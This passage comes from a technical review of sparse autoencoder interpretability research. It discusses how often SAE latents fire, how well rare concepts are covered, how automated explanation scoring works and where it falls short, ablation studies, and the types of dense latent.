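Two SAEs with the same L0 can also differ because they had different training objectives. Olmo and colleagues compared three training methods on GPT-2 Small, all with an L0 of 32. The first was the ordinary top-k rule. The second, their own gradient-aware method, adds to each latent's activation an estimate of how much switching that latent off would change the language model's prediction loss, then keeps the latents with the largest totals. It therefore favours latents that affect the output over those that only activate strongly.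 The third, end-to-end training, focuses even more on the output. It trains the SAE to keep the model's final predictions the same when the reconstruction replaces the layer's original activations, rather than to reproduce those activations.

| Training method | Median firing frequency | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-aware | 0.24% | 34% |
| Top-k | 0.43% | 43% |
| End-to-end | 1.10% | 29% |

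The gradient-aware method's latents have a lower median firing frequency than those of the other methods. Fewer of them fired on more than 1 percent of tokens, but more of them fired on over 10 percent. Their frequencies are more spread out at both ends than those of the other methods.

The end-to-end median of 1.10 percent can't describe a whole dictionary of 15,360 latents, the size the researchers generally used. In a dictionary of that size, an L0 of 32 means an average frequency of 0.21 percent. If half of the latents fired on at least 1.10 percent of tokens, more than 80 would be active on the average token, not 32. Leaving out the dead latents only lowers this to about 60. The paper says that the median comes from "a sample of latents", which may have contained too many common ones. The ordering of the three methods may still be right, but I wouldn't rely on the size of the differences,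 especially since these SAEs trained on only about 14 million tokens.

### Which rare concepts get a latent

All of these histograms describe latents that made it into a dictionary. Training selects them for how much they reduce the average loss, and a latent's contribution to that is roughly

(how often the property occurs) × (how much error the latent removes each time)

If a property occurs on 1 token in 1,000 and a latent for it removes 0.01 units of error each time, that latent reduces the SAE's average error per token by 0.00001 units. If another property occurs on 1 token in 100,000 and its latent removes 0.5 units each time, the average reduction is 0.000005 units. The second latent removes fifty times as much error each time, but only half as much overall. If the SAE has room for just one of them, training will favour the latent for the more common property.

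Templeton and colleagues report that dictionaries systematically need to be larger to contain latents for rarer concepts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) recount in *Decoding Dark Matter* that the Claude dictionaries had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but not for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might need a dictionary of a billion latents.

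If that ratio holds at other sizes, a dictionary of n latents will start to miss concepts that occur less than once in n tokens. Only live latents can represent anything, so the limit for the largest Claude dictionary would be about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. This is only a rough guide, because a latent's contribution also depends on how much error it removes. A dictionary could therefore include a strongly represented concept that is rarer than the limit and miss a weakly represented one that is much more common.

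A network can have learned a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from the Claude work. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the dictionary of 34 million latents covered only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Searching the dictionary for the rarest things the model has learned would miss the other boroughs and the streets.

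A concept without its own latent may still activate a broader one. The smallest of the three Claude dictionaries has a latent that fires for popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The largest has a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. A dictionary with only the broad latent could still help find some text about the Golden Gate Bridge, but the latent's firing frequency would be that of tourist attractions in general.

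### SAEs specialised for rare concepts

Training a dictionary with a billion latents would take a great deal of compute. Making the concepts more common in the training data takes less, and Muhamed and colleagues do this without adding latents. They start from a small sample of text on the subject, search a large general corpus for similar text, and continue training an existing general SAE on what they find.

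For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They then retrained an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B, a small language model, on the retrieved text. To compare SAEs, they replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted physics text. Continuing to train on all of OpenWebText gave the worst results. Training on text retrieved with BM25, a keyword search method, gave better results, but the improvement was smaller on physics text in a different format. Retrieval with a neural search model worked better still, and further ranking the documents by their influence on the SAE's training added little.

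They also tested whether the specialised SAE covered more rare words. For each latent, they found the ten tokens whose probability it raised most, then calculated what share of the vocabulary in physics papers appeared on at least one of these lists. The share of rare tokens on these lists was considerably higher for the specialised SAE than for the one that continued training on general web text. This means more rare words have a latent that promotes them, but not necessarily one that fires only when the corresponding concept is present.

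Even on physics text, training still favours whatever is common within physics. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried replacing the average loss with a "tilted" one:

tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

Two inputs with losses of 1 and 3 have an average loss of 2. Their tilted loss is 2.43 with t = 1 and 2.93 with t = 10, which is close to the larger loss. A high t therefore concentrates training on the SAE's worst reconstructions, which often involve rare concepts. In a small test with 64 latents, tilting lowered the errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error.

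More surprisingly, the latents of the physics SAE fired more broadly with a strong tilt. An SAE with a fixed number of latents can cover more rare concepts if each latent responds to several of them, which makes each latent fire more often. So better coverage of rare concepts doesn't have to produce rarely firing latents, and a ranking by rarity could place a latent that responds to several rare concepts well below a narrow one that covers much less.

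The most concrete results come from a test on short biographies. A classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. The researchers then removed the latents that contributed most to this reliance and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The specialised SAEs had trained on 8 million extra tokens, retrieved using just five biographies. The table gives the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier handled worst, which was 24.4 percent before any latents were removed.

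| SAEs used | After removing latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the full dictionaries, specialisation improves accuracy by 12.5 points, but retraining the classifier removes nearly all of this gain. With the small dictionaries, the gain is much larger and more of it remains after retraining, which suggests that specialisation matters most when latents are scarce. The researchers used balanced data to help choose which latents to remove, and such data might not be available in practice.

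It's also not clear that this tests rare concepts. Gender, nursing and teaching are common subjects in ordinary text, so the improvement may come from a better fit to biographies. On the test data, 908 latents in the specialised SAEs exceeded a small activation threshold, compared with 602 in the general ones, which would also be consistent with that explanation.

### SAEs trained on medical text

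In 2025, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs from scratch on medical text alone. They used about 195,000 medical questions with answers and any available explanations, roughly 50 million tokens in total. About 94 percent of the questions came from a single collection based on medical entrance exams. The SAEs were JumpReLU models trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with between 16,384 and about a million latents. The team compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for the same models.

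The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance in the activations at every L0 tested. They also preserved the model's predictions better when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. They had separate latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations, and the hair cells of the inner ear. The latents listed for Gemma Scope on medical text are mostly more generic, such as those for the word "often", for "a" and "an", and for forms of "get".

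The medical SAEs' advantage in reconstruction is expected because they specialise in the kind of text they have to reconstruct, and the uniform format of exam questions may make the task easier. The listed latents are selected examples. However, a linear formula could predict more of the remaining error from the original activations for Gemma Scope than for the medical SAEs. Such predictable error probably contains features that the dictionary could have represented but didn't, so this result somewhat supports the claim that the general SAEs missed medical features for lack of space.

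Specialisation also changes which concepts are common enough to get a latent. Suppose a disease comes up once in a million tokens of web text and once in 10,000 tokens of medical exams. By the rough rule above, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would be far too small to include the disease if trained on web text, but large enough if trained on exams. A latent for the disease would also fire a hundred times as often on the exams as on web text, so frequencies from the two kinds of SAE aren't directly comparable.

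### What counting leaves open

Most of the detailed counts above are from 2023 and 2024, and the models were small or are now old. Later studies have counted frequencies for more specific purposes. For example, Sun and colleagues studied dense latents in 2025. In 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues compared seeds, and Han and colleagues fitted Zipf-like curves to the frequencies of visual latents.

A count also treats weak and strong firings alike. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent nearly all occur on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on references to other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues found that setting small activations to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. This would also make latents fire less often, so a latent's place in the histogram depends partly on whether one treats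 its weak firings as signal or noise.

A latent can also have a low count because it misses many occurrences of a common concept, as happens with absorption. Ruling this out requires a fair sample of text about the concept, which Templeton and colleagues had trouble obtaining rigorously. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge latent fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

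Counting how often a latent fires doesn't measure how much it affects the output. Olmo and colleagues found that equally large changes to a layer's activations can differ a thousandfold in their effect on the model's prediction loss, depending on their direction. A latent that fires rarely and weakly could therefore have a large effect when it does fire, while a more active one might have little effect.

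One of the Claude latents fires on many kinds of mistakes in code, including misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, but not on a similar misspelling in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues note that this shows only that the latent responds to bugs. To test whether the model uses it, they gave Claude correct code and forced the latent to three times its normal maximum. Claude then produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist.

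## Whether rare features are easier to understand than common ones

The evidence on whether rare latents are easier to understand than common ones is thin and mostly indirect. A latent that fires on one word in a hundred thousand should be easier to describe than one that fires on every third word, because its examples have less room to differ. However, the researcher who inspected the cluster of very rare latents in early dictionaries mostly found no meaning in their inputs. A proper test would require rating many latents with known firing frequencies. Two large rating studies from 2024, on models that are now old, compare whole dictionaries and don't split their ratings by firing frequency.

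### How judges score an explanation

People can read a few hundred latents but not a few million, so language models now do most of the rating. In an older method called simulation, a model uses an explanation of a latent to predict how strongly the latent fires on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced simulation with yes-or-no tests that need less compute.

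Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, wrote a short explanation of each latent from 40 snippets on which the latent fired, with the firing tokens marked. The snippets were 32 tokens long and came from running the network on 10 million tokens of web text. A judging model then received the explanation and 200 new snippets, 100 on which the latent fired and 100 on which it didn't. In the detection test, the judge picked out the snippets on which the latent fired. In the fuzzing test, each snippet had some tokens marked, and the judge decided whether the marks correctly showed where the latent fired. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests. Across 81 explanations, human ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

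Latents for common words get low scores on detection. One latent, explained as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because many snippets where it doesn't fire also contain such a verb.

The choice of examples can also affect how well an explanation scores. For another latent, an explanation based only on the examples that activated it most strongly described buffers that separate or protect things, and it scored 0.80 on fuzzing. An explanation based on examples from the latent's whole range of activation strengths also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.95.

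### Ratings by firing frequency

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) had five people judge how readable 405 latents were, drawn from 81 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs were of three designs: top-k, JumpReLU and Gated, which computes whether a latent fires and how strongly in separate steps. All three got similar ratings, although the top-k and JumpReLU SAEs had more dense latents, meaning those that fired on over 10 percent of tokens. The ratings are almost no evidence about how readable dense latents are, because these made up less than 0.06 percent of any dictionary and a random sample of 405 latents would contain at most about 0.24 of them on average.

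The team also had a language model rate 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. This sample was large enough to include some dense latents, but the paper doesn't report them separately. The model predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, which makes the test easier than one on new text.

In June 2024, researchers at Anthropic examined the densest latents separately. In a top-k SAE with 100 active latents per token, dozens of latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. The densest latents didn't seem pathological in an SAE with 20 active latents per token and about 256,000 in total. The inspection was informal, with no published scores, and the team asked readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. If these findings hold up, high frequency alone doesn't make a latent uninterpretable. Sun and colleagues later found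 recognisable functions for some dense latents.

A comparison by Olmo and colleagues gives weak evidence that rare latents are easier to interpret. Three people rated 384 latents from SAEs trained with end-to-end, gradient-aware and top-k methods, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. They found the end-to-end latents, which had the highest median firing frequency, slightly less interpretable. The gradient-aware and top-k latents got similar ratings, although the gradient-aware ones typically fire less often. The methods differ in more than firing frequency, and the end-to-end median is doubtful.

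The scores from Paulo and colleagues allow a somewhat better comparison. The table gives medians for Gemma 2 9B. Explanations assigned at random scored 0.51 on both tests.

| Detectors tested | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, 256 most active per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
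| SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Both trained SAEs have a few dozen active latents per token, so the average latent in the larger one fires roughly an eighth as often. The larger SAE's scores are slightly higher, though the two distributions overlap heavily. The two rows for neurons are closer to a controlled test, because only the rule for calling a neuron active changes. Counting 32 neurons per token as active instead of 256 also cuts the average firing frequency to an eighth, and it raises the scores by 0.03 and 0.02. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same change raises fuzzing by 0.01 and leaves detection unchanged. Even these small gains may come from keeping stronger activations rather than from rarity itself.

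The random SAE's low scores in the table also suggest that rare firing does little to make a latent readable unless its direction is a good one. This assumes that it resembled the random SAE in another of their experiments, which had 131,072 latents with 50 active per token, so its average latent fired about as rarely as those of the large trained SAE.

The rarest latents are also the hardest to test. A full test needs 140 snippets on which the latent fires, 40 for the explanation and 100 for the score. About 30 percent of the latents in the larger dictionary fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and half of those never fired, so many had too few snippets for a full test. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 15 percent fired fewer than 200 times, so some latents seem too rare to test only because the sample differs from the training data.

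### The base-rate problem

Suppose predictions based on an explanation of a latent are correct for 95 percent of the examples where the latent fires and 95 percent of those where it is silent. On a test with 100 of each, 190 of the 200 predictions are correct. Now suppose the latent fires on 1 in 1,000 positions, and someone uses the explanation to predict its firing across a million positions of ordinary text. They correctly predict 950 of the 1,000 firings, but they also wrongly predict firing at 5 percent of the 999,000 silent positions, which is 49,950 false alarms. Only 950 of the 50,900 predicted firings, or 1.9 percent, are real.

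| How often the latent fires | Score on a balanced test | Predicted firings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 positions | 95% | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 95% | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.19% |

If a feature fires at 1 in 1,000 positions, half of the firings an explanation predicts can be real only if its false alarm rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000 silent positions. A test with 100 silent examples is too small to establish this because, by the rule of three, no errors in 100 examples is still consistent with a false alarm rate of 3 percent. At that rate, even an explanation that caught every firing would be right in only 3 percent of its predictions. Confirming a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 silent examples with no errors.

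The detection test is a little less demanding because it concerns snippets instead of single positions. A latent that fires on each token independently with probability 1 in 1,000 fires somewhere in about 3 percent of 32-token snippets. With 95 percent accuracy on both kinds of snippet, the latent would actually fire in 38 percent of the snippets where it was predicted to. But the median detection score for the larger Gemma SAE was 0.74, and if the errors were evenly split between the two kinds, that figure would fall to 8.5 percent.

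A balanced score is still useful because it measures how well an explanation separates firing examples from silent ones, regardless of how often the latent fires. However, two latents with the same score can differ greatly in how well their explanations predict firing in ordinary text, and the rarer one does worse.

### Random and similar-looking silent examples

Balanced tests also tend to give rare latents easier silent examples. Suppose "bank" makes up 1 token in 10,000, and a latent fires on it only when it means the side of a river, which is a tenth of its uses. The explanation "the word 'bank'" is then wrong about nine uses out of ten. But 100 random silent snippets contain only 3,200 tokens, so there is a 75 percent chance that none of them include "bank" and the explanation gets a perfect score.

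Suppose a latent fires only on commas in lists, and its explanation is "commas". If commas make up 1 token in 20, most random snippets where the latent is silent still contain one, so the explanation wrongly predicts that the latent fires on them. A similarly vague explanation of a rare latent would usually pass this test. Paulo and colleagues point out that most latents fire on less than 0.1 percent of the data, so random silent text can't be used to tell whether a latent detects a word in general or only in a certain context. This may explain some of the larger dictionary's advantage in their table.

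Examples on which a latent doesn't fire make a better test when they resemble those on which it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a test in which a language model writes two sentences that are as alike as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. The researchers look for latents that fire on only one of the sentences. Claude then sees the examples that activate a latent most strongly and guesses which of the two sentences activated it. The researchers designed this test because a latent for flowers, for instance, might fire on a description of one flower but not another.

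A second test gives Claude the strongest examples of two latents and has it predict which one a new example would activate. When the latents are closely related, this directly tests feature splitting. If a large dictionary replaces one base64 latent with several rarer ones, each may pass a test against random text even if nobody can explain how they differ. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant share of explanations failed to distinguish very similar latents.

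Automated agents can now search for difficult examples. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that proposes competing explanations and tests them with targeted prompts. For Gemma 2 models, its explanations were better than those written in a single attempt. Such an agent could test the "bank" latent with a sentence about a loan.

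### Ratings on networks that have learned nothing

Even a hard test only checks whether an explanation fits the latent. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether good ratings also indicate that the network has learned something. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. The paper compares Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions that had random weights. Some had noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and others were the original models before training. One version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input, and randomised everything else.

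As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained network with fresh noise, so no word had a consistent representation. They trained top-k SAEs on every version and used the fuzzing test to score explanations for 100 latents from each.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. For the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively poorly, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that ratings could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

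A random network can produce readable latents because the same word enters it as the same list of numbers each time. Random weights don't erase that consistency, so an SAE can find a direction for the word. In the untrained version of the largest model, one latent's strongest examples all contained the token "trainers", in text about tennis lessons, medical simulators or running shoes. The latent's explanation began "Nouns denoting people who train others", which sounds more like a concept than a single token.

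Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while in the trained networks the spread increased in later layers. In the random networks, latents with a wider spread generally had worse ratings. The trained networks had some latents that responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations. Such latents are better evidence of learning than a high average score.

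A latent that detects one word fires as often as that word occurs. Word frequencies are Zipf-like, so a dictionary for an untrained network could presumably have Zipf-like firing frequencies too, with some latents that are rare and easy to explain. Finding such latents in a trained network therefore doesn't show that training produced them. One can check what the trained network adds by ranking the latents of a randomised copy by rarity and comparing the two rankings.

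For Pythia 1B, the researchers also trained much smaller SAEs with only four active latents per token. The average latent in these SAEs fires four times as often as in the standard ones, yet the ratings were similar.

The results cover one family of models. Most of the SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, though a subset trained on a billion gave similar results. Heap and colleagues argue that average ratings can miss differences between SAEs on trained networks and SAEs on random ones, not that there are no differences.

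### Simple triggers and effects on output

Ratings can show whether rare or common latents more often have describable triggers, provided that the silent examples are equally hard for both, but they can't show whether those triggers are interesting. Anthropic scored this separately in its blind ratings of 100 latents, using one scale for how consistent the examples were and another for how complex the pattern was. A latent that fired only on an opening parenthesis could get 5 out of 5 for consistency but would get 1 for complexity, while one for "feelings of togetherness" would get 5 for complexity.

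*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains features in a structured language instead of free text, which makes a feature's complexity easier to measure automatically. These explanations were as accurate as free-text ones but shorter and more consistent, and the researchers used their structure to compare complexity across layers. The same method could compare rare latents with common ones.

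A low rating doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless either. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B with a detection score of only 0.6 and no simple explanation in terms of its inputs. When they activated it, the model produced words associated with reputation. Among the latents they tested at the same layer, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more explainable effects on the output. Discarding poorly rated latents before ranking the rest by rarity could remove some whose role is clear only from their effect on the output.

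## Interventions that remove or reshape selective and common features

Researchers test whether a network needs a feature by removing the feature and measuring what changes (ablation), or by training a new network that has to work without it. The experiments below on image classifiers date from 2018 to 2020, and those on SAE latents in language models date from 2025 and 2026.

### Removing selective units from image classifiers

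Morcos and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They set one unit at a time to zero on every input and measured how much the loss on test images rose. They compared this increase with the unit's class selectivity index, which is 1 if the unit responds to a single class and 0 if its average response is the same for all classes.

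On the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted a unit's importance. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Repeating the analysis with mutual information gave similar results.

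Most of the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Units in early layers were also generally more important, and selectivity rose with depth. A correlation pooled over all layers would therefore be somewhat negative even if selectivity made no difference within any layer.

Morcos and colleagues measured only selectivity for classes. A unit that detects wheels responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it can have a low selectivity index even if it responds to nothing but wheels. They left open whether their result extends to such units. They also found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero, although the average might seem less disruptive.

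### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran similar experiments but also measured the loss of accuracy on each class. One of their networks was a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

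Every scene class had the same number of test images, so a drop of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points. The drop for bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04 points, so these two classes out of 365 account for about half of the overall drop.

Removing any single unit from that layer lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. For more than half of the units, though, accuracy on the worst-hit class fell by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points, on waterfalls. One of the 365 classes would look worst even if removing a unit changed predictions at random, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control in which they rotated the layer's axes at random and removed one rotated coordinate instead of one unit. Accuracy on the worst-hit class fell less in the control, so picking the worst of many classes can't fully explain the large drops.

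*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-hit class. A simple classifier could predict that class from the unit's selectivity for each class 38 percent of the time, in networks it hadn't been trained on. Some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

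### Average and conditional effects

Both teams can be right because they averaged over different inputs. If removing a feature changes nothing where the feature is silent, then

average effect = (firing frequency) × (effect when active)

Take a common feature and a rare one in a language model, and suppose that removing them raises the prediction loss as follows:

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
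|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 50% | 0.01% |
| Rise in loss when active | 0.01 | 5 |
| Average rise over all tokens | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Total rise over a million tokens | 5,000 | 500 |

When loss is measured with natural logarithms, a rise of 0.01 makes the correct next token about 1 percent less probable. A rise of 5 divides its probability by 148, for example from 74 percent to 0.5 percent. The rare feature has 500 times the effect of the common one when it is active, but it fires 5,000 times less often, so its average effect is only a tenth as large.

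The average effect is the right measure for decisions that affect all inputs, such as which features to delete to shrink a network. To find out what a feature does, or to judge the risk on the inputs where it fires, the conditional effect is the right measure. For someone sorting hotel photographs with Zhou and colleagues' network, the relevant figure is the 15 points lost on bedrooms, not the 0.2 points lost overall.

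The average effect also depends on the data used to compute it. If the rare feature fired on 1 percent of tokens in medical text, its average effect there would be 0.05, ten times that of the common feature. In language models, removing a feature at one token can change the predictions for later tokens, so a full measure of the conditional effect has to include those changes.

A ranking of features by rarity may not match a ranking by the effect of removing them. It matches a ranking by conditional effect only if removing rarer features does more damage per firing. It matches a ranking by average effect only if the damage per firing grows faster than the frequency falls. SAE training favors rare latents that remove a lot of reconstruction error per firing, but reducing reconstruction error isn't the same as affecting the output, and the clusters of very rare latents in early dictionaries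 did almost nothing even for reconstruction.

### Training for and against selectivity

Removing one unit at a time can also miss a feature that the network stores twice. If two units carry the same information, removing either one alone does no damage, but removing both does. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five such units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

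Leavitt and Morcos had a further objection to ablation: it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit, so it can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. They added a term to the training loss instead:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean class selectivity)

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Twenty networks were trained at each setting, each with a different seed. The table gives results for an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

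| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from α = 0 |

Stronger penalties on selectivity lowered accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25 percent. A CIFAR-10 network could lose 60 percent of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and nearly all of it with a drop of about 2 percentage points.

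Training might satisfy the penalty by rotating features off the units' axes, so that each unit is less selective but some combination of units is as selective as before. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, although they hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced selectivity in most of the network rather than just moving it from single units to combinations.

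These experiments show that image classifiers can work as well, or slightly better, when their units are less class-selective. An ordinary classifier may still use the selective units it has, as Zhou and colleagues' results suggest. The experiments also don't test the effect of rare firing, because most units were still active on at least 80 percent of images at α = 0.7, where the reward for selectivity had already lowered accuracy.

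### Are dense latents a fault of training?

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, come last in a ranking by rarity. Many SAE researchers have suspected that they are faults, since SAEs are meant to produce sparse codes. Sun and colleagues tested this on an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the components of the model's activations that lay along the directions of all the SAE's dense latents, then trained a new SAE on the rest.

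The new SAE, trained after the directions of the dense latents were deleted, developed almost no dense latents. It should have developed new ones if the training procedure itself produced them. When the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents were deleted instead, dense latents appeared much as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

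The dense latents must therefore come from something in the model's activations. This doesn't show that the model uses it, because any direction along which the activations vary strongly on most tokens could produce the same result.

Sun and colleagues also found that most dense latents come in opposed pairs. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions from a midpoint. For each latent, the researchers looked for a partner with a nearly opposite direction in both the encoder and the decoder, then multiplied the two cosine similarities, so a pair with similarities of −0.95 would score 0.90. Most latents that fire on over 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. Two near-identical latents would score just as high, but the researchers checked for these and found none. The pattern held for two SAE designs and for both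 GPT-2 and Gemma.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper on the same question, reports that the latents in a pair never fire together. If each fires on 40 percent of tokens, the quantity they represent is active on 80 percent, so counting the latents separately makes it look half as common as it is.

According to the same paper, dense latents from different seeds cover the same part of the activation space but differ individually. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and Belrose's finding that the most frequent latents recurred in all nine of their SAEs, so whether individual dense latents recur across seeds may depend on the model or the SAE design. Where they vary, the region they cover together is a better guide to the model than the frequency of any one of them.

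### Six types of dense latent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B that they could explain into six types.

| Type | What it follows | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | The current topic, with a meaning that varies from text to text | Steering the model's output |
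| Nullspace | A part of the activations with little direct effect on the choice of next token | Removing the direction |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | The tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Part-of-speech labels |
| Principal-component | The direction in which the activations vary most | Similarity of directions |

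Meaningful-word latents and those that track sentences and paragraphs are mostly in early layers, context-binding latents in the middle, and alphabet latents at the end. It makes sense for some of these to fire often. To predict a period correctly, for instance, a model has to track its position in the sentence at every token.

Context-binding latents seem to track different things in different texts. A pair in layer 12 seemed to track facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model toward one latent of a pair while it continued a text, then had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.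 A rating method that relies on one explanation per latent would presumably give such latents low scores, even though they have a specific effect within each text.

The latent whose removal strongly shifted the uncertainty of the model's predictions is a nullspace latent. This effect works largely through normalization, which rescales the activations before the next computation. When the researchers froze the scale, removing the latent had much less effect. Removing some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on uncertainty, so this explanation doesn't apply to all nullspace latents.

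The final layer has 114 alphabet latents, of which only 21 are dense. One for tokens that start with R fires on 16 percent of tokens, while one for tokens that start with "br" fires on 0.6 percent. Ranking latents by rarity would put these two far apart, although they have the same kind of function.

The six types cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy sums of many sparse features, which they can't yet distinguish from truly dense ones. Only the context-binding and nullspace types are supported by interventions in the model, and most of the analysis covers a single model. There is good evidence that some dense latents serve a function in the model, but it doesn't support keeping all of them.

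### Training common latents away

Other researchers have tried to train SAEs without dense latents, including Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith in a 2025 Google DeepMind note, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. Sun and colleagues say this approach adds an ad hoc penalty to the training loss, and they believe their own results challenge it.

Suppose a model has a real property that is active on 40 percent of tokens, and a penalty keeps every latent below 10 percent. The SAE can leave the property out and reconstruct the activations less well, or it can split the property among at least four latents, each of which would look at least four times rarer than the property. But if a dense latent is just a noisy sum of sparse features, a penalty might help separate them.

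*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Group Bias Adaptation, a method that controls firing frequencies directly. It divides the latents into ten equal groups and gives each group a target frequency, from 10 percent for the first group down to 0.1 percent for the last. The targets differ to accommodate both common and rare features. Each latent's score includes an adjustable constant, the bias, and lowering it makes the latent fire less often. Every 50 training steps, the method lowers the bias of any latent that has fired more often than its target. It raises the bias only of latents that have fired on fewer than one token in a million.

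A latent between those limits keeps its bias, so the targets act as ceilings. If all 66,000 latents fired exactly at their targets, about 1,600 would be active on the average token. But a top-k SAE with 300 active latents reconstructed the activations about equally well, and the two methods have similar error for a given number of active latents. Most latents therefore probably fire well below their ceilings.

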